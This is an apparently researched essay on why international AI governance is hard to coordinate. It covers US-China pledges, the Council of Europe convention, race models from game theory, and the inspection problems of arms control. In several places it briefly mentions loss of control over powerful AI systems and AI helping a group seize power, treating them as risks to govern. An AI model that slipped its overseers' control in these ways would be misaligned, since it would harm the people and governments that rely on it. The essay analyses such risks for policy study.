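# Why international governance of AI risks is hard to coordinate, and which risks informal controls might cover

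## What is being governed, by whom and with what instruments

International AI governance is the attempt by states, companies and international bodies to limit how people build and use artificial intelligence across borders. In November 2024, for example, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later in Shenzhen, according to US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, Xi and Donald Trump agreed more broadly that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times).

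No comparable US-Chinese pledge on job losses or disinformation has come to light. Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026), which reports on the Shenzhen talks, covers trade, AI, nuclear arsenals and the war in Ukraine but does not mention job losses or disinformation. Yet a United Nations panel of scientists had warned that summer that AI could spread misinformation and disrupt labour markets, according to Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*. The lack of a pledge may be an accident of diplomacy or may result from the nature of these risks.

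### Narrow and diffuse risks

A severe narrow risk is a danger of very large harm from a small, definable set of actions. The clearest example is letting an AI system decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Only a handful of governments could do it, the forbidden act can be described in one sentence, and one instance could kill millions of people.

A diffuse risk is a harm that builds up from many ordinary uses of AI by many actors, with no single act that causes it. Disinformation, for example, does damage mainly through volume, and the people producing it range from foreign agencies to teenagers. More than one billion people now use conversational AI every week, according to the UN panel's findings in dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*, so a limit on everyday use would have to cover a very large number of people. Diffuse risks can also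 be severe. The same panel linked chatbots that flatter users and reinforce their beliefs to severe mental health incidents, some of them fatal.

Many risks fall between these extremes. A cyberattack on a power grid is a definable act with serious consequences, but criminal groups as well as states can attempt one, and the skills required are largely those that defenders use to find and fix flaws. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter, further increase the number of possible attackers. The development of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) is even harder to classify. It may carry the greatest potential harm, but it consists of thousands of engineering decisions, most of them useful and few of them alarming on their own.

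*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London institute Chatham House, instead uses the three categories of the 2025 International AI Safety Report: malicious use, malfunction and systemic risk. These categories sort harms by cause, but the number of people who would have to hold back to prevent a harm matters more for reaching agreement. A terrorist's engineered pathogen belongs under malicious use and a weapon that mistakes its target under malfunction, yet a negotiator might treat the two alike because each traces back to a fairly short list of acts that governments could name and forbid.

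### Formal agreements and informal controls

A formal agreement is a treaty or other instrument that legally binds states, with or without inspection. An informal control is a restraint that holds without a binding treaty, such as a leaders' statement, a policy that two governments adopt in parallel, a shared practice among companies, or a tacit norm.

International lawyers draw a similar distinction between organisations. The literature review *International AI Institutions* separates bodies that rest on a founding document, such as the World Trade Organization, from loose groupings of states such as the G7 and G20. It also describes "soft law", standards of behaviour that are vaguer and less enforceable than treaty rules but can still carry force, and notes that US policy has drifted from treaties towards non-binding agreements. Informal governance of AI may therefore reflect this wider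 US shift more than a second-best choice made for AI in particular.

A treaty can be fully formal and still not change any AI developer's work. A forum or an expert panel is a control only if it leads some government or company to give up a benefit it would otherwise have pursued. A claim that an informal control works therefore needs to show what was given up.

### Who has to agree

Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of specialised chips, so computing power is a reasonable first guide to which states matter. The UN panel put the US share of computing power among the world's top 500 AI supercomputers at 75 per cent and China's at 15 per cent. Those figures match Epoch AI's for May 2025, so they were probably more than a year old when the panel published them. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's current share at around 11 per cent, measured in electrical power and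 using chip ownership records from Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. The lower figure does not show that China's share has fallen, because the first estimate counts large clusters by location and the second counts chips by owner.

The United States and China have jurisdiction over roughly nine-tenths of the capacity in the supercomputer figures. Training is even more concentrated. The writer Dror Poleg, charting Epoch's database of notable models up to August 2026, finds that the two countries account for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train frontier models. A bilateral agreement would therefore cover most of the field, at least for now. But global AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so even a small share outside the two countries can soon amount to a great many chips.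 The same report identifies another point of leverage outside both countries' undisputed control, the Taiwanese company TSMC, which fabricates almost every leading AI chip.

National shares of computing power also don't show who runs the machines. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Nor does a chip's location show who uses it, because companies can rent capacity abroad. Four days before Bessent described the Shenzhen agreement, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent capacity. The US was trying to slow China's AI industry in the same week that the two governments were agreeing on human control of weapons.

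Companies also matter because they hold most of the relevant data on what AI systems can do and how they fail, as Wilkinson and colleagues point out. A government that promises restraint is making a promise about the conduct of firms it may only partly understand. According to the news report *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures in September 2026, with no formal mechanism to enforce it. The accord is an informal control within one country and places no obligations on Chinese developers.

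Middle powers, states with diplomatic or economic weight but no leading frontier developers, have less AI development of their own to restrain and want more from other countries. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chairs the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, told UN News (republished by allAfrica) that the concentration of frontier developers in two countries "leaves other countries with a lot of questions". Wilkinson and colleagues argue that worry about access to the technology has made these states less keen on strict rules. Middle powers can still convene meetings, run testing institutes and write standards. On military uses, though, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, see no way to reach a broad consensus without starting with the United States and China.

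### The existing instruments

Five instruments make up most of the international machinery as it stood in late 2026.

| Instrument | Members | Binding in law? | Restrains any developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI | 21 signatories, including the US, UK, EU, Canada and Japan; not China | Yes in form, but not yet in force | Not so far |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | 40 experts from every region; a forum for UN member states | No | No |
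| AI summits | Governments, companies and other guests of a changing host | No | Only through voluntary pledges |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU; not China | No | No; members compare testing methods |
| US-China dialogue | The two governments | No | No known limit |

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. Parties must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Their duties include assessing risks and giving people a way to challenge decisions a system makes about them. According to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), the treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention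 on Artificial Intelligence* listed one in October 2026, made by the EU that May.

Signing still legally obliges a state to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. But the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, whose analysis Portfolio reports, calls the convention "expressive hard law", legally binding in form but so far mostly a signal in practice. Governments gain reputation when they sign and can put off the domestic changes.

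Ratifying the convention would not change much for frontier developers. According to the Council of Europe's summary, the convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security. Research and development are also exempt unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each party decides how to cover private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to them directly, while the EU will rely on its AI Act. The only binding treaty in the field therefore deals mainly with diffuse harms, such as discrimination and opaque decisions, and leaves out the military danger on which Trump and Xi reached their unwritten understanding.

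The UN process produces knowledge and discussion. Its scientific panel, which has no regulatory role, first met in March 2026 and issued a preliminary report on 1 July, days before governments gathered in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue. A fuller report is due in 2027. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel's members said that policymakers need evidence to govern AI, but that once the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. One advantage of the UN process over the convention and the institutes' network is that China takes part. Chinese institutions want the UN to have a larger role. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, argue for a system centred on the UN and cite Beijing's proposal for a World Artificial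 Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

The summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and have since moved to other hosts, including Paris. Their most durable product may be the network of safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models. The network has dropped the word "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In July 2026 it completed its first guidance on good testing practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Agreement on how to test models is useful groundwork, but it doesn't prevent anyone from releasing one. The institutes also can't count on access to models. Until 11 October 2026, the Trump administration blocked US laboratories from giving the British institute early access to theirs.

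There is little evidence about the current state of the new US-China dialogue on AI. *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, links to an 11 November item in which the Treasury secretary announced the dialogue's launch, which does not commit either side to a limit.

### A hypothesis and its rivals

This record suggests the hypothesis that informal controls can hold severe, narrow risks in check, while diffuse harms are hard to govern internationally with any instrument. If only a few parties can commit an act and each would suffer from its consequences, each has its own reason to abstain and few others to monitor. When millions of users cause the harm, a promise between two presidents influences almost none of them.

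Some experts lean this way. Kerry and colleagues described US-Chinese cooperation on AI as tentative and narrow, with its most concrete focus on avoiding unintended conflict from autonomous weapons. Wilkinson and colleagues, who are pessimistic about global governance in general, allow that limited coordination is possible "in narrow domains". But coordination is weaker than restraint, and the Shenzhen agreement may not have required any restraint. Bessent himself said that human involvement in major operations had "nothing to do with competition". If neither military wanted to hand such decisions to a machine, the pledge is easy to keep and proves little. The Council of Europe convention is some evidence against the other half of the hypothesis, since 21 signatories agreed on a text about diffuse harms, but with one ratification in two years it may not count as governance.

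One rival view is that only a binding treaty would suffice, and that an informal restraint will last only until somebody gains by dropping it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and several of OpenAI's founders have called for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear sites. In October 2026 around 400 scientists from 34 countries, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for an international body to oversee the containment of AI models capable of cyberattacks. They argued that voluntary commitments were not enough, but did not say that only a treaty could work. The other rival view, which Wilkinson and colleagues defend, is that little governance of any kind will happen before a crisis makes inaction too damaging.

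The three views predict different things. If a government or company kept to an unwritten limit despite a real disadvantage to itself, and no disaster had prompted it to, that would be evidence for the hypothesis and against both rivals. If informal restraint on a narrow danger broke down as soon as someone saw an advantage in abandoning it, that would favour the treaty view. An international rule that measurably reduced a diffuse harm would refute the second half of the hypothesis, even if the first half held up.

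## Why governments race when all would gain from restraint

Two governments can each want a limit on AI, know that the other wants it too, and still fail to keep one. Game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose, explains how this happens. Suppose two states each choose between racing, which means developing or deploying AI as fast as possible, and restraint, which means accepting a limit. In this example, with made-up numbers, each state gets a payoff of 3 if both choose restraint. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both race, neither pulls ahead, and each ends up with 1 after the expense of racing.

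Suppose a government scores 5 if it races while its rival holds back, 3 if both hold back, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while its rival races. Each government does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and score 1 when they could have scored 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not solve it, because a government gains most from racing when it is sure its rival will hold back. Both will hold back only if something changes the scores, such as a penalty for racing, or if they face the same choice repeatedly and can detect and punish violations.

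### Adding a shared disaster

These payoffs do not include the risk that a limit is meant to reduce. Suppose that racing can cause an accident, such as the loss of control over a powerful AI system, which lowers each state's payoff by 20 no matter who caused it. The chance of an accident is 15 per cent if one state races and 18 per cent if both do. A lone racer can now expect 5 minus 15 per cent of 20, or 2, which is less than the 3 it would get from mutual restraint. But if the other state races, restraint is still the worse choice. A state that holds back can expect 0 minus 15 per cent of 20, or −3. If it races too, it can expect 1 minus 18 per cent of 20, or −2.6.

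This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint if it expects the other to restrain, and racing otherwise. If p is the chance that the rival restrains, restraint is worth 3p − 3(1 − p) on average and racing is worth 2p − 2.6(1 − p). Restraint is worth more once p exceeds about 29 per cent. A government could therefore do better by holding back even if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to race.

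Small changes in the danger change that threshold a lot. Each pair of payoffs in the table lists the result of restraint first and the result of racing second.

| Loss to each side | Accident risk: one races / both race | If the rival restrains | If the rival races | Restraint pays if the chance of a restrained rival is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3 or 5 | 0 or 1 | Never enough |
| 20 | 15% / 18% | 3 or 2 | −3 or −2.6 | At least 29% |
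| 20 | 12% / 15% | 3 or 2.6 | −2.4 or −2 | At least 50% |
| 20 | 5% / 6% | 3 or 4 | −1 or −0.2 | Never enough |
| 2 | 15% / 18% | 3 or 4.7 | −0.3 or 0.64 | Never enough |

A government that races alone gains 2 more than it would under mutual restraint, so if an accident means a loss of 20, the chance of one must exceed 10 per cent to outweigh that gain. If the loss is only 2, no probability is high enough, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

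Once its rival is racing, a government's best choice depends on how much danger a second racer adds. Joining the race gains it 1, while three more points of risk lower its payoff by only 0.6. If a second racer added more than five points, the loss would exceed the gain, and the government would do better to hold back. A government may therefore believe that AI is extremely dangerous and race anyway, because it thinks its rival has already created most of the danger.

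The two governments may also have different estimates, and one confident government is enough to start a race. Suppose one believes the 15 and 18 per cent figures and the other believes 5 and 6 per cent. The more confident government races whatever its rival does. Once the worried one understands this, it does better to race too, even though it regards the race as a mistake.

An informal control is more likely to work in an assurance game than in a prisoner's dilemma. A leaders' statement doesn't change the reward for breaking it, which is the obstacle in a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, the same statement can work without any penalty if it raises each side's confidence above the threshold. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) make a similar distinction in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, a survey of ways to govern the technology. They argue that norms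 can hold by themselves where the obstacle is coordination, because everyone gains by following the same ones, but that strong states or international bodies must apply explicit rewards and sanctions where actors gain by deviating.

They think the competitive case is more likely for AI. Most current systems use the same underlying techniques, so a commercial advance can quickly become a military one, and states will want the power that faster economic growth brings. Their coordination case, which covers matters such as technical standards, is easier than an assurance game because the main worry is that countries will adopt incompatible rules. In an assurance game, a government has to worry about being the only one to hold back.

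The same paper points out that a state's interest in a limit depends on whether it expects to win. A state that doesn't know whether it would gain or lose from a race has reason to favour rules that contain the race and protect the losers. As it grows more confident of winning, it wants fewer rules, or rules that mainly keep others out. That may be one reason a country with a large lead in computing power, such as the United States, would be reluctant to agree to a general limit.

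### How the race models work

The example above treats racing as a yes-or-no choice and the odds of an accident as fixed. In practice, a government or company can choose how hard to race and how much safety work to cut. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with several teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and each choose how careful to be.

Each team in their model has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and an upper limit μ, and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

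As one would expect, the danger falls as enmity falls and as capability counts for more relative to corner-cutting, which a larger μ represents. Adding teams usually increases the danger. When μ is 2, enmity is total and no team knows any team's capability, even its own, the model's formulas give no risk of disaster for two teams and a 60 per cent risk for five.

The authors were surprised to find that the risk of disaster can rise when teams know each other's capabilities. When all capabilities are public, the leading team sets its safety level at its lead over the runner-up divided by e, the level of enmity between teams. With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and so accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster. When each team knows only its own capability, a strong team can be careful because it will probably win anyway. Only weak teams take large risks, and a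 weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. For two teams with full enmity and μ at 2, the risk is 42 per cent when capabilities are public and 33 per cent when each team knows only its own.

Secrecy can increase the risk when enmity is lower, so the model does not show that governments should hide their progress. If e and μ are both 0.5, the same formulas give a risk of 78 per cent with private information and 67 per cent with public information. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can get in the way of the trust an agreement needs.

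The result also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this assumption for a race between two states. In its model, a lead only improves a state's odds of winning, and the "decisiveness" of the race determines by how much. A small lead nearly settles the outcome when decisiveness is high, but when it is low, luck matters a great deal and cutting corners helps little.

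They find that knowing a rival's progress can make a race safer or more dangerous. Two states that learn they are far apart compete less, since the laggard has little chance of winning and the leader has little to fear. If they learn that they are close, they cut safety drastically. Public information is more dangerous than private information only in highly decisive races. In the case they plot, with enmity at 0.9, public information makes the race safer below a decisiveness of 6 and more dangerous above it. At 6, a lead equal to a tenth of the whole safety scale gives about a 65 per cent chance of winning.

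Their examples come from the Cold War. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile programme, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building quickly. By the time it learned of the error in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 also set off a race, but in that case the Soviet Union really was slightly ahead and had demonstrated it publicly. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret, and its rivals were not prompted to do the same.

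These cases fit the model but are a weak test of it. The paper selected them as illustrations and concedes that decisiveness is hard to quantify. It infers decisiveness from the certainty with which officials and scientists spoke about the technology. A similar exercise for AI would have to rely on statements by companies and governments that may have reasons to exaggerate.

In the basic model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, only the winner can cause a disaster. An extension in which the loser's carelessness also counts probably suits AI better, since either side's systems could go wrong. Both sides then choose less safety, because each bears only part of the consequences of its own choices. If both sides' carelessness matters equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its own capability, each state's safety level can fall by 45 per cent.

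All these calculations concern a single contest, with no chance to wait and learn. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, adds time to the model. Two states gradually gain knowledge of a technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a modest version that it understands fairly well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster. A state that reaches the top level of knowledge can deploy without risk, so waiting is worthwhile if the rival waits too.

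Whether a close race is dangerous then depends on how hostile the two sides are. If they are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard deploys a risky version only if it catches up. A capable laggard that badly wants to avoid losing will deploy a risky version while it is still behind, and the danger falls if it catches up. This conflicts with the simpler model, in which a visible near-tie is the worst situation. The results differ because a state in this model may learn to deploy safely if it waits, which gives it a reason to do so. Chinese progress towards the American frontier could therefore raise or lower the danger, depending on how hostile the two governments are and whether time makes the technology safer.

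Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can make a disaster more likely. In one of their calculations, with fairly low enmity between the two states, both always deploy the most powerful version they can if each attempt carries less than about a 17 per cent chance of disaster. Just above 17 per cent, there is an equilibrium in which the laggard holds off, and the overall danger is lower. Research that brings the risk per attempt from just above that level to just below it can therefore increase the overall danger. Past a certain level of safety, further improvements reduce it.

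In the payoff example, too, if the accident risk falls from 15 and 18 per cent to 5 and 6 per cent, two states that could have restrained each other will both race, and the chance of an accident rises from zero to 6 per cent. This doesn't make safety research a bad idea, since mutual restraint was never guaranteed. But restraint that depends on a shared fear of accidents may weaken as the technology becomes safer.

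In their calculations, a moderate incentive to trade safety for performance can also produce an assurance game, in which each state refrains from the riskier versions only if it expects the other to refrain. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes one way to change the incentives themselves, a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The bargain can be self-enforcing, meaning that each side does better by keeping it even without a court or an inspectorate to punish violations. But when the rewards of being ahead are high, it works only for some sizes of gap between leader and laggard.

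### Whether racing is in a government's interest

People disagree about which of these games describes AI. The most debated race is the one to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans at every kind of mental work. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs the case for racing before arguing against it. Supporters of a race have to believe that AGI is feasible soon and that whoever controls it first gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. They also have to believe that their country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that some rival is racing or soon will be.

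These ideas have had official support in Washington. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI. Donald Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that the survival of the free world is at stake.

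In the payoff example, the belief that a lead is decisive raises the lone racer's prize above 5, while the fear of falling behind lowers the payoff of a state that holds back when its rival races. Once the prize exceeds 6, racing is the better reply to restraint even with a 15 per cent chance of disaster, and the assurance game turns back into a prisoner's dilemma. If instead the prize stays at 5 and the payoff for holding back alone falls from 0 to −5, before counting the accident risk, mutual restraint is still possible, but a government needs to be 84 per cent sure that its rival will hold back, up from 29 per cent. A government that dreads losing more than an accident therefore has a reason to demand strong assurances, but racing against a rival who would certainly hold back is justified only if the prize is large enough or the accident risk small enough.

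Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question how much the winner of an AI race would gain. A system with a large advantage over today's AI might not have one over the AI of a rival a few months behind, and a rival could steal the leader's model, train its own on the leader's outputs or sabotage the leader's data centres. They also cite the history of earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that a lead in AI would not quickly bring military dominance. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that even AI far beyond human ability could easily overcome the countermeasures that protect a nuclear deterrent. If he is right, a nuclear-armed state that lost the race could still deter the winner from attacking.

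The usual reply is that AI systems may soon speed up AI research, so that a small lead quickly grows into a large one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this could happen, but argue that very fast progress would also make the resulting systems harder for anyone to control, and a government that loses control of its AI gains no advantage. This is a good argument against assuming that the winner of a race would benefit from it, but it applies less to a government that considers the technical problem of control largely solvable.

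They also think that supporters of racing underestimate the harm it could do. Even AI that does exactly what its owner wants could help a small group seize power or give a frightened rival a reason to attack first. Racing would leave less time to make laws and agreements that address these dangers. It would also undermine much safety research, since testing whether a model is dangerous achieves little if competition keeps developers from stopping when the results are bad. Supporters answer that researchers need advanced models to study and may need advanced AI to help with the work, so slower development would slow safety research too.

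Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put their conclusions into a payoff table. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which a government gets 3 if both sides hold back, 4 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. They then lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 to reflect their arguments about risk, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 to reflect their doubts about a decisive advantage. They say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. But with those numbers, racing is never worse than restraint. Both give 3 if the rival holds back, and racing gives 1 instead of 0 if the rival races, so a government with any doubt about its rival would still race.

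If racing alone were worth slightly less, the game would become an assurance game, but even at a value of 2.9, a government would have to be 91 per cent sure of its rival's restraint before it did better to hold back. The paper notes that only the order of its numbers matters, and it leaves aside the possibility that a catastrophe such as human extinction would be much worse than a rival's victory. Including that possibility could greatly strengthen the paper's case, because if a second racer adds enough to the chance of extinction, a government does better to hold back even when its rival races.

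Rendall and colleagues add that racing could lead to war. Governments cannot count AI capability as they count missiles, so two rivals may both believe they are ahead, or one may fear that it is about to lose its nuclear deterrent and act while it still can. This danger makes mutual racing worse for both sides and so strengthens the case for restraint. But a government may still race if it expects a rival's race to expose it to the same danger whether or not it joins.

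Researchers also disagree about whether the United States and China are already racing. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that they were not, since governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, talent still moved between countries and many advanced models were open-weight. A year later Rendall and colleagues still saw no sign that China was determined to race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, treats the race as already under way and expects it to intensify. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country that wants to win the race has reason both to avoid limits on its own developers and to slow its competitors, and US restrictions on China's access to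 chips fit the second aim.

Others think racing is almost inevitable. In the preliminary paper *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) argues that AI development is a dilemma in which each side always does better by defecting. He cites Russia and Ukraine, which went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years despite international talks on weapons. The comparison is weak because two armies already at war have far less to lose from escalation than two states at peace.

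Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a government should do if its rival is certain to race. They consider such certainty unrealistic, because a government's own conduct influences what its rival does. That influence could make restraint the better choice even in the original prisoner's dilemma, which includes no disaster. Suppose the rival would hold back with a probability of 80 per cent if it saw restraint, but only 20 per cent if it saw racing. Restraint would then be worth 2.4 on average and racing 1.8. The calculation assumes that the rival sees the choice in time to respond. If a government can race in secret, it can get the payoff of 5 before the rival finds out.

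## How violations could be detected, and what inspection costs

If two states deal with each other for years, each can answer a violation by dropping its own restraint. The fear of losing a rival's cooperation can make restraint worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma, but it deters less if the rival takes too long to notice a violation.

### How slow detection undermines restraint

Suppose the states play the earlier prisoner's dilemma in every period. Each gets 3 if both show restraint and 1 if both race, and a state that races alone gets 5. Let the patience factor d, a number between 0 and 1, be what a payoff of 1 in the next period is worth today. Suppose also that the other side discovers a violation after k periods and then races forever.

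A state that keeps the limit gets 3 in every period, which is worth 3/(1 − d) today. A state that breaks it gets 5 for k periods and 1 in every later period, which is worth (5(1 − d^k) + d^k)/(1 − d). Restraint is at least as good if

3 ≥ 5 − 4d^k, or d^k ≥ 0.5.

This means a payoff one detection lag from now must be worth at least half as much as the same payoff today. The table shows how much patience this requires, and adds a case in which the payoff from racing alone is 7 instead of 5.

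| Periods before retaliation | Patience needed if racing alone pays 5 | Patience needed if racing alone pays 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

If the rival notices a violation within a month, a government will keep the limit even if it values next month's payoff only half as much as this month's. If discovery takes a year, the government must value next month's payoff at no less than 94 per cent of this month's to keep the limit.

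The patience factor also reflects the chance that the contest continues. If a government sees a 10 per cent chance in each period that someone will win the race for good, its patience factor is at most 0.9. At 0.9, restraint is still the better choice with a detection lag of six periods, but not seven. The calculation also assumes that retaliation removes the violator's lead. If the violator built a much better model before being caught, and mutual racing was now worth 3 or more to it, no amount of patience would make restraint the better choice.

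Detection doesn't have to be certain. If a violation has a fixed chance q of being detected in each period, the same reasoning gives a required patience of 1/(1 + q). The required patience is 0.80 when that chance is 25 per cent and 0.91 when it is 10 per cent.

### What inspectors give away

A government could shorten the lag by letting inspectors in. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that governments seldom do this because inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also see enough to help an enemy.

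In their model, one state might arm and another might monitor it. Monitoring must make discovery likely enough to deter cheating (the transparency requirement). It must also not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to abandon the deal and exploit what it has learned (the security requirement). A deal with inspections is possible only if the least openness that deters cheating is still safe for the inspected state. False alarms make a deal harder, because a state that risks punishment even when it complies has less reason to comply.

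The model implies that if inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, some deal would always be possible, even if one state could arm quickly and the other could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, a state that broke the deal would gain nothing it could not have gained without one, and both sides would save the cost of an arms race until the violation.

Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. Recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings show officials worrying that inspections would endanger the regime. Almost all the obstructed visits involved sensitive sites such as his palaces and the Special Security Office, which concealed the weapons programmes and also protected Saddam. The fear was reasonable, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Coe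 and Vaynman conclude that without this danger Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. The recordings support their account of Iraq's motives, but the claim about the war is more speculative, because the United States was already trying to overthrow Saddam.

The treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles shows how better inspection methods can help. In the early 1980s, Washington proposed access to any missile-related site at any time. Moscow refused, and US officials eventually decided they couldn't accept it either. Later in the decade, the United States proposed intrusive inspections of just one production facility, with a sensor that could identify banned missiles without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Both governments knew some violations might escape notice but judged the risk acceptable. Inspectors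 also measured neutrons to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside, according to Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*.

The arms races that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40 per cent of all military spending in the past two centuries, though that figure doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a trusted third party could inspect states and report only whether they were complying, but each side would have to believe that the other had no spies in the inspectorate. Better remote sensing and more open societies would also help. US officials in the Cold War thought their country's openness put it at a disadvantage, since the Soviet Union could learn a lot without inspections and the US could not. An agreement with China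 would probably raise the same complaint.

### Why AI is harder to inspect than nuclear material

Inspectors need to see more when military and civilian uses of a technology are hard to tell apart. Inspections also reveal more when armed forces and businesses use the technology widely, because a visit to check one use can expose many others.

By the 1970s, long-range missiles were fairly easy to tell apart from civilian space rockets, because the missiles sat in hardened silos and the rockets flew from well-known launch sites. Neither had many other uses, so inspecting them would reveal little else about a country. A uranium enrichment plant is harder to judge from outside because it can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. But nuclear facilities are fairly isolated from the rest of a country's economy and armed forces, so inspectors learn little there about its aircraft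 or tanks.

A ban on anti-satellite weapons would have been hard to verify. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it. Inspections close enough to determine a spacecraft's purpose would have exposed sensitive information about the many military and commercial uses satellites had by the late 1970s. The United States and the Soviet Union held three rounds of talks on such weapons between 1978 and 1989 but never agreed on a ban.

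AI is more like a satellite than an enrichment plant, because the same model can plan a delivery route or an airstrike, and examining its code and parameters to find out which would expose valuable secrets. Inspectors could also steal the model by copying its parameters, a danger that missile inspections did not pose. Limits on conduct rather than technology, such as a ban on attacking power grids, avoid some of these problems because other governments can judge an act by its effects. However, they may learn of a violation only after the damage is done.

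People who propose an international AI inspectorate often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, that private companies lead its development, and that it is digital and hard to detect. Fujimoto and Benz add that nuclear weapons evolved over decades, whereas AI may advance during negotiations. They also note that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can check against objective standards. No comparable measurement shows in advance that an AI system will cause harm. Methods for translating a model's internal workings into terms people can understand do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

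Hatz replies that differences can make a comparison useful, because they can show which policies would not transfer. Failures can also be instructive. After the Second World War, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear activities. According to one interpretation that Hatz reports, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. China might see an AI inspectorate the same way if the inspectorate's rules preserved the current American lead in computing power.

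### What inspectors could check

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) divides detecting violations into finding out where AI chips are, how people use them and what the resulting systems can do. Each is harder to establish than the one before.

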